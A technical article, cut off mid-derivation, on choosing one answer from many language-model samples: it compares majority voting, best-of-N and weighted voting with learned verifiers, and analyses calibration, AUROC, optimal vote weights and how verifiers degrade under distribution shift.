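# When to trust a learned verifier less than a majority vote

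## Choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions and answers to the same question. Developers use this randomness by having the model attempt a hard question dozens or thousands of times, in case a later attempt succeeds where the first failed. This needs no retraining, only more computing time when the question arrives. The system must then return one answer from many candidate solutions, many of which conflict.

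A model called the *generator* writes candidate solutions, and systems choose among them in two main ways. *Self-consistency*, or majority voting, returns the final answer that the most candidates reached. The other method uses a *learned verifier*, a second model trained to score candidate solutions for correctness. A verifier can select a right answer that only one candidate in a hundred reached, which majority voting cannot do. But a verifier learns to score from the questions and solutions in its training data, and on different material its scores can be wrong without anyone noticing at the time. In those cases a majority vote, though crude, can be more reliable.

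### Why selection limits accuracy

The case for drawing many samples rests on *coverage*, or pass@N: the share of questions for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Researchers usually draw one large pool of $N$ candidates per question, count the correct ones ($C_i$ for question $i$), and estimate from it the coverage at any smaller budget $k$, averaged over $Q$ questions:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

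The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that $k$ candidates picked at random from the pool are all wrong. If one candidate in a pool of ten is correct and $k=4$, that chance is 0.6, so the question contributes 0.4.

Coverage can keep rising with more samples while the accuracy of the selected answer barely improves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of that year, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways of picking an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark of grade-school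 word problems, they also read 105 solutions with correct answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. At least there, most correct samples were not lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to choose from.

The vote stalls on a question when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a generator gets a question right in 5% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 30%. After 100 attempts, the right answer has almost certainly appeared at least once (the probability is $1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$), but the vote has settled on the wrong one, and further attempts only make that result more certain. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as samples accumulate, the accuracy of the majority vote converges to the share of questions whose most common answer is right.

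Using logs from Brown and colleagues, they put this limit at 0.87 on GSM8K for the same Llama model, compared with coverage of 1.00. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, an even smaller Llama model reached coverage of 0.88 in 256 attempts, while the vote levelled off at an accuracy of 0.45 after about 64. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. The vote got the other problems right because the wrong answers were spread over many values, so the correct answer was still the most common.

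The gap appears with few samples too. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* that with only four samples from small open models, a perfect selector would have beaten the vote by 18 points on JEEBench (problems from India's engineering entrance examination), 12 points on MATH-500 and 6 on GSM8K. They also show that any selection rule can beat the vote by at most coverage minus the vote's accuracy. It can fall below the vote by at most the share of questions on which the vote is right but the candidates disagree, since a rule has no choice to make when all the candidates agree. But coverage can be much higher than the accuracy a real selector could reach, because on a ten-option multiple-choice test, fifty blind guesses would include the right option more than 99% of the time.

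### Three selection rules

Let candidate $i$ of $N$ end in the final answer $a_i$, and let the verifier give it the score $s_i$, usually between 0 and 1. Self-consistency uses the answers alone:

$$\hat a_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *Best-of-N* returns the answer of the single candidate with the highest score, however few others agree with it:

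$$\hat a_{\text{best}} = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i s_i$$

*Weighted voting* adds up the weights of all candidates that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w(s_i)$$

Here $w$ turns a score into a voting weight. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) gives a general form in which $w$ only has to increase with the score. The usual choice is the raw score, $w(s)=s$. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal weight, which generally differs from the raw score.

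Ten candidates for one invented question show how far apart the rules can land.

| Final answer | Scores of the candidates that reached it | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.61, 0.42, 0.39, 0.35, 0.28 | 5 | 0.61 | 2.05 |
| 15 | 0.81, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 | 4 | 0.81 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Self-consistency returns 12, best-of-N returns 20 and weighted voting returns 15. Nothing in the table reveals which is correct.

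An answer's weighted total is its number of votes times its average score, so weighted voting lies between plain voting and best-of-N. The spread of the weights determines how close it is to either. If the verifier reported $0.8+0.1s$ instead of $s$, the ranking would stay the same but the scores would fall in a narrow band. The totals would become 4.2 for the answer 12 and 3.5 for 15, and the weighted vote would match the plain one. If the original scores were instead raised to the tenth power, the lone candidate at 0.93 would outweigh all the rest, as in best-of-N. Drawing more samples does not remove the differences between the rules. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the accuracy of both the weighted and plain votes converges to fixed limits. For the weighted vote, the limit depends on the generator and the verifier, not on the number of samples.

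Both kinds of voting require a program that can tell when two candidates give the same final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) therefore restrict the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to problems with a fixed set of answers. Numbers, multiple-choice letters and short expressions qualify if the software recognises equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5, but essays do not. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) documents a related difficulty in problems with several correct answers. Where a proof checker can certify a candidate outright, coverage turns directly into accuracy. The choice between a vote and a learned verifier matters in the many cases where answers can be compared but not certified.

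### How verifiers learn to score

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Its training needs only questions with known answers. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) follows the standard recipe: sample 16 solutions to each of about 7,300 questions from the MATH training set, mark every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and train the verifier to predict the mark. For a solution with mark $y$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and score $s$, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

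$$-\left[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

which punishes confident mistakes most heavily. Averaged over many similar solutions, it is lowest when the score equals the actual chance of being right. The marks are cheap but coarse, since a solution that stumbles onto the right number through bad reasoning counts as right.

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each reasoning step, so its training data needs a label for each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the sources of these labels. Human annotators labeled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used collection. Math-Shepherd instead has a generator complete the solution several times from a given step, and labels the step based on the outcomes. OmegaPRM scales this up with tree search. Another language model can also label the steps, which is cheaper but noisier. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues,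 2025) uses this method outside mathematics.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these labels do not all measure the same thing. An annotator judges whether a step is correct, while sampled continuations estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which depends on the generator that writes them. Training on a solution also commonly stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. That assumption fits badly when a solution later corrects its error.

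A PRM's step scores must be combined into one number before it can rank whole solutions. Common choices are the minimum, the product and the score of the last step. For three steps scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, these give 0.4, 0.32 and 0.9. The product, which *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses, also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36 and four steps at 0.8 to 0.41, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scored lower. The minimum would rank the longer one first. Lee and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in their experiments, though the minimum did slightly better. Liu and colleagues cite other tests in which the best choice depended on the PRM.

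A *generative verifier* writes out a check of the solution before it gives a verdict, and the check can cover the solution as a whole or go step by step. No ready stock of correct checks exists to train on. Lee and colleagues therefore sample checks from a large reasoning model, discard those whose verdict contradicts the known label, and train the verifier to reproduce the rest. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

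$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

The generative verifiers average their scores over several independently sampled written checks, 16 per solution in mathematics. Writing all that text takes much more computing time than outputting a number directly, and the same time could have been used to generate more candidates.

### Early history, 2021–2023

The methods behind the first results are still used almost unchanged, though the models are obsolete. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K dataset and the outcome-trained verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained the verifier on 100 sampled solutions per problem, each labelled by its final answer alone, and at test time returned the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with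 175 billion. However, accuracy fell when the verifier ranked more than 400 candidates, and with 100 candidates, a majority vote among the top three to five was more accurate than the top one alone.

The following year, Wang and colleagues dropped the verifier and used a majority vote. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's own length-adjusted probability for the solution gave 74.1%, because those probabilities hardly differed between candidates. In *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier with supervision on individual steps. When choosing among 1,860 candidates on MATH, their process reward model (PRM) reached 78.2% and an outcome reward model (ORM) reached 72.4%, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues.

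### Distribution shift and two measures of a score

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the questions and solutions in a verifier's training data and those it scores in use. Liu and colleagues classify these shifts by whether the domain, the question or the response has changed. A verifier trained on mathematics may have to score answers to history questions, and one trained on school exercises may have to score solutions to olympiad problems, or to familiar problems in another language or layout. A new generator can cause a shift even when the questions stay the same. For example, Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer responses.

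Shifts in domain, difficulty, generator, length and format rarely occur alone, since harder questions tend to produce longer solutions and a new generator changes both length and format. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* avoids a generator mismatch by training its verifier on samples from the same generator and sampling procedure used at deployment. A majority vote has no training data of its own, so it has no such mismatch between training and use, but it depends on the generator, which may also do worse on unfamiliar questions.

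Two measures describe the quality of scores, and one can stay put while the other collapses. *Calibration* is agreement between a score read as a probability and the observed frequency of correct answers: among solutions scored near 0.7, about 70% should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators sort $n$ solutions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by score, take the gap in each bin between the share correct and the mean score $\bar s$, and average the gaps by bin size:

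$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share correct}(B_m) - \bar s(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose 15 is the right answer in the table above. The four candidates with scores below 0.5 average 0.36, and none is correct. The six with higher scores average 0.72, and four of them are correct. The gaps are 0.36 and 0.052, which gives an error of 0.175.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. If 15 is the right answer, the table has 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. The correct candidate scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. The same scores would give an AUROC of 1.00 if 20 were right and 0.04 if 12 were right. Evaluators often pool solutions from many questions before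 computing AUROC. High scores on easy questions then raise it but don't help choose among the candidates for one question.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Compressing the table's scores to between 0.8 and 0.9 leaves AUROC at 0.79, but it raises the calibration error to 0.46 and switches the weighted vote from the right answer, 15, to 12. Best-of-N gets this question wrong in both cases, despite the respectable AUROC, because one wrong candidate has the highest score.

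## The condition under which a plain vote beats a verifier

A majority vote is affected only by the generator's mistakes, while best-of-N and weighted voting are also affected by the verifier's. Whether the scores are worth that risk on a given question depends on how far ahead the most common answer is and how differently the verifier scores correct and wrong solutions. Both can be expressed in the same unit using probability theory, which gives a condition for when the scores should overturn the vote.

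### What each rule needs

For a plain vote over many samples to succeed, the right answer only has to be the one the generator gives most often. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also covers the case where one wrong answer is exactly as likely as the right one, in which the chance that the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one approaches one half as the number of samples grows.

As the number of samples grows, an answer's total per sample in a weighted vote approaches the answer's probability times the mean weight of the solutions that reach it. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the weighted vote is right when this product is largest for the right answer. They also remark informally that if the verifier gives correct solutions higher scores on average, the weighted vote's accuracy has a higher limit than the plain vote's. This can fail on a question where many solutions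 share one wrong answer and the verifier scores them highly. Suppose 40% of solutions are right, with a mean score of 0.6. Another 30% share one wrong answer and have a mean score of 0.9, and the last 30% scatter over many wrong answers with a mean of 0.1. Wrong solutions then average 0.5, which is less than the correct ones. But the popular wrong answer totals 0.27 and the right answer 0.24, so the weighted vote picks the wrong answer, while the plain vote picks the right one.

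*Best-of-Majority* proves that a weighted vote can stay wrong however many samples it uses, even with an exact reward function, because a wrong answer's frequency can outweigh its lower score. If the right answer scores 1 but appears in 5% of samples, and a half-right answer scores 0.5 and appears in 30%, the half-right answer beats the right one by 0.15 to 0.05.

Best-of-N is right when the highest-scored correct candidate beats the highest-scored wrong one, the fact from which Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start their analysis. With two candidates the arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the probability that a single candidate is right, and $r$ the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one *to the same question*. Both candidates are right with probability $p^2$. Exactly one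 is right with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the verifier then picks it with probability $r$. The chance of success is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,r \;=\; p + p(1-p)(2r-1)$$

A vote between two candidates succeeds with probability $p$, since a disagreement leaves only a coin toss. So with two samples the verifier beats the vote exactly when $r$ is above 0.5. For larger $N$, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success when no two scores tie:

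$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the score of a random correct candidate and $H(y)$ is the probability that a random candidate, right or wrong, scores below $y$. Each of the $N$ candidates is right with probability $p$, and a candidate with score $y$ wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $H(y)^{N-1}$. When $N$ is large, this probability is close to zero for all but the highest scores, so only those scores matter, and a verifier with a good $r$ can still choose badly.

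### The optimal weight of a vote

Kuang and colleagues derive the optimal weight by asking which answer is most likely to be right, given all the candidates and their scores. They assume beforehand that each of the $m$ possible answers is equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable answer is then the answer $a$ under which the observed candidates and scores are most likely.

The derivation uses two independence assumptions. Given the right answer, the candidates are independent of one another. Given a candidate and the right answer, that candidate's score is independent of all the other candidates. The likelihood of the evidence is then a product with two factors per candidate, one for its answer and one for its score.

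If $a$ is the right answer, every candidate that ends in $a$ is correct and every other candidate is wrong. Write $f_1(s)$ for the probability of score $s$ among correct solutions and $f_0(s)$ for its probability among wrong ones. The generator is right with probability $q$, and Kuang and colleagues assume that its errors fall evenly on the other answers, with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$ each. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

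$$\log L(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\bigl[\log f_1(s_i)+\log q\bigr]+\sum_{i:\,a_i\neq a}\Bigl[\log f_0(s_i)+\log\tfrac{1-q}{m-1}\Bigr]$$

Now extend the right-hand sum to all candidates, and subtract the same terms again for the candidates that ended in $a$. The extended sum is the same whichever answer is under consideration, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is a weighted vote:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}w_i,\qquad w_i=\underbrace{\log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)}}_{\text{verifier}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}}_{\text{generator}}$$

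The verifier's term is a log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when a score is more common among correct solutions, negative when it is more common among wrong ones, and zero when it is equally common in both. The generator's term is positive when the generator does better than a random guess among the $m$ answers. A weight can therefore be negative, so that another vote for an answer lowers its total. Kuang and colleagues found negative weights at low scores in the generator and verifier pairs they examined. Raw scores between 0 and 1 cannot lower a total, since even a solution scored at 0.02 adds a little to it.

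If the score is a perfectly calibrated probability on the question at hand, the log-likelihood ratio becomes $\log\frac{s}{1-s}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The generator's accuracy then cancels, and the weight is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\log(m-1)$. With four possible answers, a score of 0.25 gets a weight of zero, 0.5 gets 1.10 and 0.9 gets 3.30. The optimal rule therefore counts a vote scored 0.9 three times as much as one scored 0.5, whereas weighting by the raw score would count it only 1.8 times as much.

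If a verifier's scores have the same distribution for correct and wrong solutions, then $f_1=f_0$ everywhere and its term is zero. Every vote then carries the same weight, so under the theorem's assumptions a plain majority vote is optimal as long as $q$ is above $1/m$.

An older form of the rule comes from jury theory. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that when voters choose independently between two equally likely options, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is the generator's term with $m=2$. In their example of five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, following one of the best two is right 90.0% of the time, a plain majority 87.7% and a weighted vote 92.7%. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends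 the two-option result to voters who submit any kind of evidence, such as a degree of belief. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove the rule for language models and $K$ options, with a weight of the same form as the generator's term. When all voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the plain vote is again optimal. Ai and colleagues apply this to repeated sampling from one model.

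The theorem also gives the condition for overturning a vote. Let answer $A$ lead answer $B$ by $n_A-n_B$ votes, let $g$ be the generator's term, and let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the sums of the verifier's log-likelihood ratios over the candidates for each. The leader should keep its place over $B$ when

$$(n_A-n_B)\,g \;>\; E_B-E_A$$

When the leading answer has a large lead or the generator is reliable, the verifier must be better at separating right answers from wrong ones to justify overturning the leader. A verifier that barely separates them cannot justify it. If the inequality holds against every rival, the optimal vote and the plain vote return the same answer, so a rule that overturns the leader gives the verifier's scores too much weight.

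When most samples are already right, a verifier has little to correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a verifier on questions whose 32 candidates included at least one right and one wrong. When the majority was correct, the vote was nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing. On GSM8K, the verifier did slightly worse than the vote.

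### A worked example

Ten samples give answer A five votes, B three, and C and D one each. The verifier, which can only accept or reject, accepts one of A's five samples and all three of B's, and rejects the rest. The generator is right 40% of the time and there are four possible answers, so its term is $\log(0.4\times3/0.6)=\log 2=0.69$.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones on familiar material. An acceptance then has weight $\log(0.9/0.2)+0.69=2.20$, and a rejection has weight $\log(0.1/0.8)+0.69=-1.39$. If it accepts 60% of correct solutions and 55% of wrong ones after a distribution shift, the weights become 0.78 for an acceptance and 0.58 for a rejection.

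| Answer | Accepted | Rejected | Total before the shift | Total after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3.35 | 3.08 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 6.59 | 2.34 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1.39 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1.39 | 0.58 |

B wins before the shift and A wins after it, although the ten candidates and their verdicts are the same. Each answer's probability is its exponentiated total divided by the sum of the exponentiated totals. B has a 99.9% chance of being right before the shift and 29% after it, when A has 61%. A system that kept using the old weights after the shift would still give B a 99.9% chance, even though B is probably wrong.

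Simpler rules give the same result in both cases. A weighted vote that counts each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0 gives B three points and A one. Picking one accepted candidate at random returns B three times in four.

The same figures show what happens over many questions of this kind. If the system submits a random accepted candidate, Iyengar's formula puts its accuracy at

$$\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

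where $s$ is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts and $a$ is the share that it accepts and that are also correct. With ten samples this comes to 75% before the shift and 42% after it, hardly better than one unchecked sample at 40%. A plain vote over ten samples, with wrong answers spread evenly and ties broken at random, is right 62% of the time in both cases. The shift has moved the verifier from 13 points above the vote to 20 points below it.

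Real verifiers can do better or worse than a plain vote. On MATH, with 32 samples per question and results averaged over five generators, Kuang and colleagues measured 57.1% accuracy for the plain vote. Best-of-N reached 61.8% with one process reward model, Qwen-PRM-7B, and 52.7% with another, Qwen-PRM800K-7B.

The two error rates do not matter equally in this example. If the verifier still accepted 90% of correct solutions, it would have to accept more than 86% of wrong ones before A became the better choice, because a verifier that seldom rejects correct solutions makes A's four rejections strong evidence against A. If it accepts only 60% of correct solutions, the threshold drops to 49%. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 verifier models in three domains and found that they accepted a smaller share of correct solutions as problems got harder, while their rejection of wrong solutions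 showed no consistent trend. No single pair of rates therefore fits every question, and weights that suit the average question can favour the wrong answer on a hard one.

### Where the independence assumptions fail

The theorem adds up the evidence from each candidate as if each were an independent observation. Kuang and colleagues list this among their limitations, and it can make the totals imply far more confidence than the evidence supports.

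Several candidates that reach the same wrong answer often share the same plausible mistake, and a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. In data that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If different judges miss the same mistakes, repeated verdicts from one verifier can hardly be independent. In the worked example before the shift, the odds for B over A are about 20,000 to 1. If B's three acceptances rest on the same reasoning and so amount to one observation, and A's four rejections do too, the odds fall to 2 to 1.

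The votes have a similar problem. The theorem treats samples as independent given only the right answer and the generator's accuracy, and it assumes that errors scatter. Samples from a model are independent given the question, but a generator with a misconception about that question repeats the same error in sample after sample. If eight of ten samples agreed and the other two went to different answers, the theorem would give the eight a 98% chance of being right, using the accuracy and four options of the worked example. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a smaller "nano" model.

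Ai and colleagues spread each voter's errors evenly across the wrong labels by shuffling the option labels at random for each question. But all the voters on a question share the same shuffle, so if they favour the same wrong option, their votes still go to the same label. The proof that a plain vote is optimal therefore needs independence as a separate assumption, though Ai and colleagues also extend their results to a setting without it.

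When voters' errors are dependent, a unanimous vote can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three people, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. Each of the other two is independently right with probability $r$, so all three can agree only if they are all wrong. With $r=0.8$, the majority is right 64% of the time, while a rule that follows a split majority but rejects a unanimous verdict is right 68% of the time. A plain vote is optimal when voters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, but this contrived example shows that it need not be optimal otherwise. When the generator's errors cluster, a verifier helps only if it has some ability to recognize the errors in that cluster.

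### Ranking within a question and the scale of scores

Best-of-N uses only the top score, while weighted voting uses the size of every score, so the same error can be harmless under one rule and decide the answer under the other.

| Change to the scores on one question | Best-of-N | Weighted vote with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every score | No effect | No effect |
| Adding the same positive amount to every score | No effect | Moves towards the plain vote |
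| Raising positive scores to a high power | No effect | Moves towards best-of-N |
| Lifting one wrong candidate to the top | Returns a wrong answer | Often survives |

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a weighted vote fails even though the scores rank the responses perfectly. Four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each. The fifth is correct and scores 2. Best-of-N selects the correct response, but the weighted vote selects the wrong answer by 4 to 2. If the correct response had scored 5, the ranking would have been the same and the weighted vote would have selected the right answer.

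In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) make the scale of the scores adjustable by giving a response with score $c$ a weight proportional to $\exp(c/T)$. A large $T$ approaches the plain vote, and a $T$ near zero approaches best-of-N. Their scores come from the generator rather than a trained verifier. In the most successful variant, the score is the probability the model gives to "true" when judging whether its own response is true. Ten samples weighted by the raw scores matched a plain vote over 14.8 samples on average, and tuning $T$ raised that to 18.6. The rankings stayed the same, so the whole difference came from the scale.

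Zhou and colleagues also give an extreme example of pooling inflating the AUROC, with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are right, and all ten score 1. One response to the hard question is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when the questions are pooled but 0.5 within each question, because all responses to the same question have the same score.

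Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of correct-wrong response pairs in which both responses belong to the same question. In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs do. The within-question part is 0.5 and the between-question part is $81/82$, so their weighted average is 0.9. $\lambda$ shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, and is at most 0.01 for 100 questions with equally many responses each. Improving a verifier from chance to a perfect ranking within every question would then raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.005, even though best-of-N would go from a random pick to full coverage.

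The gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC depends on the score. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts whether an attempt will succeed from a model's internal activity after only four tokens of text. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems, which is about chance, so it had detected which problems were easy but not which attempts would succeed. Iyengar tested a trained verifier of software patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, and found an AUROC of 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks. The verifier's average score for a task correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it, but the verifier kept most of its ability to rank attempts when they were all at the same task.

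Calibration across questions can mislead in the same way. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared confidence scores and found that the one with the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, helped the weighted vote least. It ranked the correct response first in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The model's probability of "true" helped most, with a higher calibration error of 0.030 but 62.3% of pairs ranked correctly. A score that depended only on each question's difficulty could be perfectly calibrated, but it would give every response to a question the same weight, so the weighted vote would be identical to a plain one.

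Even when the average within-question AUROC is above chance, a verifier can perform below chance on many questions. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) computed a separate AUROC for each problem. On 83 coding problems, the reward model averaged 0.865 and was above chance on 96% of them. On 27 mathematics problems, it averaged 0.597, but its AUROC was 0.443 or lower on at least a quarter of them. On those problems, letting the verifier choose between two candidates would be worse than taking the first one.

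## What goes wrong in a verifier when its inputs change

New material usually differs from a verifier's training data in several ways at once, so a drop in accuracy could have any of several causes. Researchers have tried to find the causes by changing one part of the input or training data and keeping the rest the same.

### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar responses

In an early experiment, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the prompts and responses given to a reward model, separately and together. The model scores summaries. Given a text (the prompt) and two summaries of it (the responses), it should give the higher score to the summary that people preferred, and guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers machine-translated the English prompts, the responses or both into French,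 Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times the drop from translating the prompts. It also made the model more overconfident, while translating the prompts slightly improved its calibration.

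A second test inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. Accuracy again fell further when the damage was in the responses, but calibration error rose and then fell. Accuracy dropped faster than confidence under light damage, but under heavy damage confidence collapsed too, leaving the model better calibrated than on clean text. This calibration is useless for selecting responses, because a model that guesses between two responses at random and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The model's results on translated text resembled those on text with about 15% of its words damaged, a level at which it was overconfident. LeVine and colleagues warn that people's original preferences may no longer hold for heavily scrambled summaries, so the results for heavy damage are only indicative.

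The summary study used an old model and a task with no right answer. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested verifiers on correctness and found larger losses. The verifiers checked translations of ordinary sentences into formal logic, first in their own domain and then on six datasets written in other formal styles. The outcome reward model (ORM) had an AUROC of 0.762 in domain but only 0.51 to 0.58 on the six unfamiliar datasets, close to chance. The process reward model (PRM) started at 0.756 and kept or slightly improved that score on three datasets, but fell to between 0.56 and 0.63 on the other three. The best generative verifier started at 0.961 and stayed at 0.83 or higher on five datasets, but fell to 0.642 on the sixth. Two verifiers that score about the same on familiar material can therefore differ a great deal on unfamiliar material. However, the wrong candidates in the unfamiliar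 datasets were made by synthetically altering correct translations, and a generator's own mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

### Scores that barely depend on the question

If a shift in the prompt matters so little, a verifier may barely use the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open reward models for mathematics. They removed the question, removed half of the solution steps, or paired each solution with a question from elsewhere in the dataset, then had the verifier pick the best candidate from the altered input. The table shows the average accuracy of the selected answers on four mathematics benchmarks for three generator-verifier pairs.

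| What the verifier received | Qwen 7B generator, PRM, N=16 | Llama 1B generator, ORM, N=8 | Llama 1B generator, PRM, N=8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one answer | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question, second half of the steps | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question, first half of the steps | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
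| Full solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the ORM still raised the Llama generator's accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 10.4 points when it had the question. Xu and colleagues also measured how much each alteration changed the ranking of the candidates, using 4 to 32 candidates per question. Removing the question changed the ranking least at every number of candidates, and its effect shrank as the number grew. Removing the first half of the steps changed it far more. Removing the question also changed the scores little. Substituting a question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, particularly on GSM8K.

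They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. The results with the question removed support this, but part of the effect may not reflect a flaw in the verifier. A written solution usually repeats the relevant numbers and states what is being solved for, so the verifier can recover much of the question from it. The mismatched questions are weaker evidence. Every candidate is a bad solution to a question it was not written for, so even a perfect verifier could not rank the candidates meaningfully. The collapse to below the accuracy of a single answer suggests that the Llama-based verifiers do compare the solution with the question when they have one.

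The danger is greatest when a solution is based on a misreading of the question but its reasoning is otherwise sound. Only a comparison with the question would expose the mistake, so a verifier that relies mainly on internal consistency will score the solution highly. If the generator often produces solutions with the same misreading, the verifier will favour all of them.

### Long solutions and corrected mistakes

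A PRM makes a separate judgment of every step, so a longer solution gives it more chances to go wrong. Lee and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct, given that all earlier steps were, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate of it. If the score of a solution with $T$ steps is the product of its step scores, its error on a logarithmic scale is a sum:

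$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\log \hat u_t-\log u_t\bigr)$$

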